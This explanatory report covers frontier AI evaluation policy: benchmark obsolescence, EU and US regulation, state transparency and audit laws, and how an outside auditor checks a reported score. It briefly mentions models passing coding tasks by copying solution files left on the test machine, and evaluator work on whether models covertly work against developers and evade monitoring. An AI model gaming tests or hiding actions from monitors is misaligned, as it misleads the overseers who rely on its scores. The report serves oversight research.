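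Benchmarks can lose their value in less than the three years a standards committee usually takes to adopt one. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within months of making it, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness passed 60% about six months after the benchmark appeared. A committee that started adopting either benchmark the day it appeared would have finished long after the test stopped being useful for comparing the best models.

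Slow procedures suit matters that change slowly, such as definitions, statistical methods and rules for disclosing attempts. A separate body could maintain the tasks and replace them without reopening the standard, much as NIST plans to add datasets to AITE. Reporting formats can also become outdated. A template written in 2023 would probably have had no field for the memory settings that greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score. A template therefore needs both a fixed list of fields and a general requirement to disclose any setting known to affect the score substantially.

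### Developers as experts and interested parties

Standard-setters need developers' help because developers control access to unreleased models and know how those models work. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, which lets evaluators see abilities that refusals would hide. NIST says AI 800-2 reflects CAISI's experience working with leading American AI organisations.

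A company can use the same knowledge to steer a standard towards its own strengths. OpenAI identified a real problem with how ARC-AGI-3's harness handled memory, and fixing it also greatly raised OpenAI's scores. A committee without developers might have missed the problem, but one that developers controlled might have adopted OpenAI's settings without checking whether they disadvantaged competitors.

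Companies that sell evaluation services have interests too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the renamed CAISI. It tests how models handle requests that could serve useful or harmful purposes. Scale evaluated about 30 advanced models and reported that the best were roughly 67% accurate. The government gained a new test with unpublished questions and expertise it might have struggled to hire. But Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. A standard that relied on DualChem would need rules about who can see the questions, just as FrontierMath needed them when OpenAI owned most of its problems.

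Publishing the comments on a draft makes such influence easier to detect. NIST puts submissions on its documentation draft into the public record. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2, although disclosure rules could still make the emails public. Princeton's researchers and the civil society groups published their own comments, so outsiders can check whether a final version adopts their proposals, but outsiders can't check this for a developer that commented privately.

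## What do governments require before a model is released?

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. The US federal government invites developers to share some models early but doesn't require it, while California and New York require developers to publish reports. None of these governments requires different developers to run the same test and publish the scores.

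### The European Union's duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, usually those above the compute threshold, "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission expects developers to address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

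Until harmonised standards exist, developers can meet the law's requirement for "standardised protocols" by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by showing that they comply in other ways. They must examine the dangers the law specifies, but the law does not yet require common tests, so they choose the tasks, test harness and scoring themselves.

The Code limits that choice by requiring internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Suppose model A's developer tests it on 200 hacking exercises. The developer must rule out that A passed by finding an answer file, show how well success in the exercises predicts success against a real company's network, and make sure that another team with the same materials would get about the same result. Model B's developer could meet the same requirements with 50 different exercises, and the results then couldn't be used to rank the two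 models at hacking.

Under the Code, developers should also draw out a model's capabilities as well as people likely to misuse it could, so a low score caused by poor prompts is not acceptable evidence of safety. But developers define their own levels of risk and decide which ones they can accept, so one might add safeguards once its model completes 30% of its test exercises, and another only at 50%.

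Companies that sign the Code send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a report on a model's risks. They prepare this report before the model goes on sale in the EU, though their own staff may already be using it. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can compare two developers' reports, but a customer usually can't.

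### What enforcement has followed since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million and reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission does not have to do so, and the Act has no approval stage, so a developer that has done its own evaluation can release a model without waiting for an official one.

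The first formal requests for information went out within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Another asked about safety, security and independent outside evaluations. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the regulator, says companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

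etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. If the Commission ran every advanced model through the same environment, it would have the common protocol that the Code lacks. It has given no details of the tests, and it may never publish the scores.

By November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, asking how many had occurred, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation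 results and compute figures. The signatories are campaigning for tougher enforcement, but their description is accurate, since the developer picks the test, runs it and writes the report. As of early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined anyone or withdrawn a model under these powers.

### The US order and its classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model qualifies after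 consulting other officials.

Developers can then take three voluntary steps. They can ask the government whether a model still under development is above the threshold. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They can also help choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

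One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that Trump withdrew an earlier draft in May, partly because its review period was longer.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service analysis for members of Congress, identifies three ways the voluntary design could leave gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. If A's developer took part and B's refused, even the government would have no comparison of the two models.

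Refusing a pre-release review may be risky, because the government has already intervened after a release. In June, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance. A developer might reasonably prefer a private 30-day review to a suspension after customers have started relying on the model.

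### What is public about the August framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that it consists of cybersecurity assessments of how well a model can attack computer systems. A White House official confirmed to CBS News that the government would discuss the framework with industry partners, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

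The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing AI models but did not disclose the document, its metrics or the date on which companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

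Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is a share of tasks solved, a time horizon or a panel's judgement. They also don't know how many attempts a model gets, or whether the NSA or the developer configures the harness.

Yet the order comes closer to a common protocol than anything in EU law. If the agencies put every participating model through one benchmarking process, officials could compare A and B directly. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so A's developer might learn how A did. A customer has no right to the result and could not check a claim that A had fallen below the threshold.

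### The objection to the NSA's double role, and the case for secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework's credibility because no qualified outsider can catch errors. The benchmarks described earlier suggest that such errors are likely. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and it found the faults only after well over a year of use. A similar fault rate in the classified benchmark could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold without anyone outside government noticing.

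The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. Government agencies would keep the final decision. Using these centres would probably help to find faulty tasks, but it would do less to reduce the concentration of authority, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of them.

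The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. A realistic hacking test may contain unpatched software flaws or imitate the networks that the government most wants to protect, so publishing the tasks would help attackers. It would also let developers train their models on the tasks. If the threshold were public, developers could keep their models' scores below it. Foreign intelligence services could use published results to identify the model most worth stealing.

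Classification also limits who can do the testing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, says outside testing organisations are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). He was arguing for government testing, but his point about clearances also supports secrecy.

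These reasons justify hiding the tasks, and perhaps the threshold and the scores. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the margin of error, which would be of almost no use to an attacker. NIST's AITE programme plans to publish metrics and uncertainty while keeping its questions hidden, and the classified process could do the same without revealing how to break into a system.

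### CAISI's voluntary agreements

CAISI runs a separate voluntary programme. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST receives each company's major new models before and after public release. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the office also works with Google DeepMind. The executive order only requires the lead agencies to consult NIST, so CAISI and the NSA could test the same developer's model under different protocols and produce two results.

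According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every leading developer. Only a few of CAISI's evaluations are public, and the most detailed are of Chinese models, so the public knows less about what CAISI found in unreleased American models.

Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, for example by supplying versions of their models with reduced safeguards. But it also means a developer can mention the government's tests in its own announcement and choose which findings to quote. If, when each model went on sale, CAISI released even a single score measured under the common conditions of its published comparisons, readers could compare new American models without relying on the developers' own protocols.

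### California and New York require reports

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially changed model. Every report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

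These larger companies must also publish a framework that describes the thresholds at which they consider a capability dangerous. The law lets them choose the thresholds and the tests. One developer could write that its model gave "no meaningful help" with biological weapons. Another could write that novices completed 12% of a laboratory procedure with the model and 10% without it. Both would be summarising their results, but only the second would give readers a figure to compare. A template such as STREAM, the proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would make such summaries more comparable, but SB 53 doesn't require one.

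California's law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions. The larger developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

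New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. An office within the Department of Financial Services would carry out the law. It could make reports more comparable by asking every developer for the same fields, but the duty in the bill is for each developer to follow the framework it wrote. Illinois has a similar law and is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

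These laws do little to help someone compare how well two models program. The European and state rules cover catastrophic or systemic risks, and the executive order covers hacking. Most figures in a launch announcement describe performance on useful work, such as repairing code or answering science questions, and developers can still measure that however they like.

### Federal bills that would make testing compulsory

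Several proposals in Congress would go further. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make the order's voluntary review mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

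According to MeriTalk, the review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. The developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations, which would determine whether every model took the same test. The Federation of American Scientists' objection would be stronger here, because the agency's judgement could delay a product rather than only label it.

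Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory testing at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the senators consider planning for extreme scenarios a strength of the bill. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would instead put NIST in charge of testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The choice of agency matters for comparison because NIST usually publishes its methods, while an intelligence agency or a nuclear weapons department has good reasons not to.

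The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, would also mandate evaluation before deployment, but its main concern is discrimination.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, relies mainly on reports and outside verification. According to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, the bill would require developers to post a machine-readable report before or when they deploy a new or substantially changed model. Software could then line up the same fields from every company, which SB 53's free-form summaries don't allow, but the format would not require companies to run the same tests. The bill also covers catastrophic risks from models that companies use only internally, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

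The original bill would have replaced the state safety laws. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now reworking it to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

Two further proposals have not been introduced as bills. Senate negotiators, including the Republican leader John Thune, have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a draft that would require developers, including Anthropic, to test frontier models, disclose the findings and have the models independently evaluated. The draft would override certain state laws.

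The prospects for these proposals are uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas to adopt. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump has resisted new rules and could veto a bill. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends that month, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

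### The regimes side by side

The last two rows describe bills that have not become law.

| Regime | What it fixes | Binding? | Before release? | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A report to the regulator, quality criteria for tests and a compute threshold for coverage | The Act is; the Code is one way to comply | Yes | Summaries at most |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified protocol and threshold for cyber ability | No | Yes, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No |
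| CAISI agreements | Access for government testers | No, developers choose to join | Yes, and afterwards | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | A report | Yes | Before or at release | Yes, as summaries with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework | From 1 January 2027 | The framework covers a developer's frontier models | The framework is |
| American AI Security Act | An NSA review, with details left to regulations | Would be | Yes, 30 to 60 days | No duty to publish reported |
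| FRONTIER Act | A machine-readable report | Would be | Before or at release | Yes |

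## How can an outsider check a reported result?

The European and state laws described above rely on results that developers produce themselves, and government testers keep most of their own results private. A customer who wants to trust a developer's figure needs an outsider to audit it, which means checking it against stated criteria. How much an audit can establish depends largely on what the developer lets the auditor see.

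### Auditing model A's 84%

Suppose A's developer plans to announce that A scored 84% on 500 coding tasks, without mentioning the second try. It hires an auditor to check the score before the launch. The auditor makes six checks, each of which needs different access:

| Check | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Is the tested model the one going on sale? | The model's files, or digital fingerprints of them made on the developer's servers |
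| Which protocol and software version produced the score? | The test code, settings and record of changes |
| How did the model pass? | Full logs of each attempt, preferably with the model's reasoning |
| Does a rerun give a similar score? | A working copy of the model, the original test setup and a computing budget |
| How large is the margin of error? | The result of every try on every task |
| Did the developer leave out any runs? | Computing bills, the internal database of experiments and interviews with staff |

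A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one number in the model changes. If the tested files and the files on the customer servers have different fingerprints, the 84% was measured on a different version of A. The developer may have trained A further or compressed it since the test. An auditor who can only send A questions over the internet has to trust the developer about which version is answering.

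The settings file shows that A had two tries at each task. The auditor also checks whether the scoring program changed during the test, because the developer might have scored some answers by an old rule and others by a new one.

A passed 420 of the 500 tasks. The auditor reads the logs of 60 passes chosen at random and finds three in which A copied a solution file left on the machine. If the same 5% rate held for all 420, 21 passes would be invalid and the score would fall to 79.8%. But with so small a sample, the true number of invalid passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 58, which would put the score between 72% and 83%. The auditor therefore needs to read the rest. Even if all 60 had been valid, as many as 20 of the other 360 could easily have been invalid.

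Next, the auditor reruns 100 random tasks with one try each, and A solves 58. That is too far below 84% to be chance, and the gap shows how much the second try contributed. A rerun is less useful for catching small errors. With two tries per task, any result from about 77% to 91% on 100 tasks is consistent with a true score of 84%, so the rerun would probably miss a score inflated by two points.

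An outsider can recalculate the margin of error without access to the model. For the reported 84%, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 80.8% to 87.2%, entirely above the invented 80% threshold for extra safeguards. However, many of the tasks come from the same software projects, and A tends to solve or fail related tasks together. If this doubles the variance, the interval becomes 79.5% to 88.5%, and A is no longer clearly above the threshold.

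Unreported runs are the hardest to find, because the files the developer hands over may contain no trace of them. If scores vary by about 1.6 points from run to run, publishing the best of five runs adds 1.9 points on average. The auditor can compare the developer's computing bills with the work it disclosed. If the developer disclosed one full run of 40 million tokens and the bill shows 200 million, it has to explain the other 160 million. Some may come from crashed runs or practice tasks. A developer could also hide runs by charging them to another team's account, so the auditor may need records from the whole company.

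### What a correct figure leaves open

The auditor could now certify how many of the 500 tasks this version of A solved, and under what conditions. If the launch announcement says that A "repairs software like a professional", someone also has to check whether the test supports that claim by asking where the tasks came from, whether the projects' own programmers would accept A's repairs, and how A does on new tasks. Experienced programmers can judge this better than people who can only read logs and recalculate averages.

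An outsider can learn little about how a company behaves from a test score, even if the score is accurate and the test is sound. The developer may have promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80% and never added them, or its staff may have used the model for months before anyone tested it. To find out, an auditor needs to read internal policies and records of decisions and talk privately with employees.

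*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify leading developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor would use many of the same steps to check a safety claim as to check a reported coding score, but the proposal does not focus on ordinary claims that a model can do useful work.

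Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own metrics instead of only confirming results on tests the company selected. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. If A's developer retrained the model a week after the audit, the finding of 84% would lapse.

### Four levels of assurance

Two companies can both call a result "audited" when one auditor read a summary and the other inspected the servers. To make the difference visible, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

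- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for advanced AI generally.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
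- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** require auditors to take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Neither level is feasible yet, technically or organisationally.

In the hypothetical audit, an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the developer's own list of test runs. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out that the developer had hidden runs, altered logs or substituted another model. If AAL-4 audits aren't yet possible, every audit today depends partly on the developer's honesty. These audits are still useful because many problems with published scores, such as faulty tasks and mismatched harnesses, don't involve fraud.

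An assurance level describes the audit, not the model. If two developers passed AAL-2 audits using different coding tests, readers still could not rank their models.

The proposal's long list of authors includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models and could gain work if companies adopted it. (The paper notes that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim.)

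### How much access outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators often have little time and limited access to models and information, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. A developer could argue that letting evaluators send questions to the model for a few days is appropriate, but such limited access would rule out most of the checks in the table.

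Outside testing is also still less common than internal testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly across different developers' system cards.

Developers accept that third-party assessments can be useful. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, wrote that they can help confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supplement a company's expertise, but recommended them only "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly describes them as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards.

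More access also creates risks for the developer, since someone who can copy a model's files could leak them. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix of access types and their risks. For A's audit, the developer could calculate the fingerprints while the auditor watched, so no model file would leave the building. Reruns could happen on the developer's machines, but the auditor would then have to trust those machines.

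### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on how this should work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
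- Each company should host several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as security or privacy.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding should continue in such cases.
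- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

These conditions would give A's auditor enough access to look for unreported runs and enough freedom to publish what those runs showed. The conditions would standardise how evaluators work without requiring any particular test. The letter points to AEF-1, a standard that sets such terms and has had some early adoption, but says much more work is necessary.

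OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators, each with a different job. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Carry out two assessments, on alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
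| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment |

Of the four tasks, Transluce's comes closest to checking whether a test supports a claim. None of them involves recalculating the scores on OpenAI's launch pages or running a competitor's model under the same conditions.

OpenAI says that, depending on the evaluation, assessors can see saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to its researchers. This access would be enough for most of the six checks on model A. The published list doesn't include computing bills, which an auditor would want when looking for missing runs. OpenAI promises public reports, and Goodfire will publish its findings even though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

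### The White House Accord

OpenAI says these agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement with four layers of controls and audits. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees the results.

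The outside auditor has to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This assessment covers company practices, so an auditor could do it properly without examining any benchmark scores.

On 3 December, the White House announced dates for the next steps, the broadcaster CNA reported. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They may therefore hire auditors a month before settling the standards the auditors will presumably apply. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January.

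None of these late-2026 arrangements requires companies' results to be comparable. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If the companies agreed, one evaluator working inside several of them could run the same protocol in each and publish the scores side by side.

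### What Illinois and California have enacted

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's main safety section. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Act uses the same revenue and compute thresholds for large developers as California's SB 53. The audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets these criteria if that is later.

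That section contains duties much like SB 53's, including publishing summaries of risk assessments and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor might therefore have to check a published score from a biological weapons test, because a false score could break the law. The audit would not normally cover A's coding score or whether two companies used the same test.

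The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make it hard to recalculate a margin of error from thousands of task results unless the developer provides a computer for the calculation.

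The audit takes place once a year, regardless of when models are released. If an audit ended in January and the developer released a model in February, customers could use the model for almost a year before an audit covered it. The law therefore serves more as a check on past claims than as a condition for release.

California has taken a different approach with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

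SB 813 creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations". These organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists the law as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, says that it sets requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence, and convenes working groups to help identify safety standards. Those groups could recommend a common test, but the law lets companies decide whether to seek an assessment.

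### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the auditor still has a reason to be lenient, because if it reports that A's 84% took two tries, it may lose next year's contract to a less thorough firm.

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that assigns the auditor.

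An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version dropped this waiting period. It bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start talking to the developer about a job as soon as the audit ends.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside organisations that help evaluate their models, and that a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the money. Philanthropic funding removes the direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on one or two donors may still be reluctant to disappoint them.

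### Who may publish the findings

Illinois developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and the copy they send to state officials is also redacted. As under California's SB 53, developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information but must explain why. They don't need prior approval for these redactions, so if A's developer treated its test settings as a trade secret, the public might see the 84% but not the number of tries.

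The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions give evaluators more control by leaving them the final say over their text and limiting how long any redaction process can take. Under the Accord, outside auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the one-page text does not require publication. Brundage and colleagues prefer a compromise in which the board, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report and the public receives a shorter one with the same standard structure.

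### Who decides which auditors are competent

The Accord calls for independent assessments but does not specify who is qualified to do them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation (formal recognition of an auditor's competence). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

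Both have a commercial interest in the answer. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule requiring accreditation could bring it customers and keep out competitors. Her criticism of the Accord is still correct, since the text doesn't define an independent auditor. But accreditation could favour firms experienced in checking paperwork over small research groups that can spot a model cheating on a test. Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

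Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation in tiers, with endorsements for specialities, so a group could qualify to test cyber abilities without qualifying to review a company's governance. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would enforce standards, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The rules for California's register cover independence and conduct, and auditors must supply information and pay a fee, but the digest mentions no test of their technical skill. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with experts on the safety of advanced models, but does not create a body to accredit auditors.

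### Whether companies act on outside findings

Even a competent, independent audit is of limited use if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models, and 179 of these met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer.

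The study counts a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. The 86% of warnings with no counted response may therefore include some that companies acted on without saying so. The study also covers only published reports, so it would miss a flaw that an evaluator reported privately and the developer fixed before release.

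The study also looked for public evidence that governments had responded to a wider group of 211 adverse findings. It found policy responses to 40 of them, only one of which involved binding action. The Belfer Center researchers conclude that formal procedures for responding to findings and following up on them, like those in other regulated industries, could make companies respond more consistently.

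Illinois has part of such a procedure. The auditor must report any material failure to comply and recommend improvements where needed, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to adopt the recommendations or correct a published figure. If a similar audit covered A's coding score, the auditor could report that the 84% took two tries, and the developer's launch page could still show 84% without explanation.

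## Should a common measurement be a condition of release?

An audit can reveal that model A had two tries at each task, but it can't show how A compares with model B unless someone runs both models in the same way. Governments could make that run a condition of release. They could instead make developers describe their own tests in a common format, or leave measurement voluntary until the methods improve. For the invented models, these policies would have the following results:

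| Policy | What has to happen before release | What readers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory common tests | An outside body runs both models under one protocol | With one try per task, A scores 60% and B scores 81% |
| Compulsory common reporting | Each developer runs its own tests and describes them in the same format | A's 84% took two tries per task and B's 81% took one |
| Voluntary measurement | Nothing | Whatever the two developers choose to disclose |

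### The case for compulsory common tests

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to support laws that required only transparency. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 he called them insufficient, citing the effect of Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity. He now wants qualified outsiders to test models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He also wants a government agency that can block or withdraw a model, based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service.

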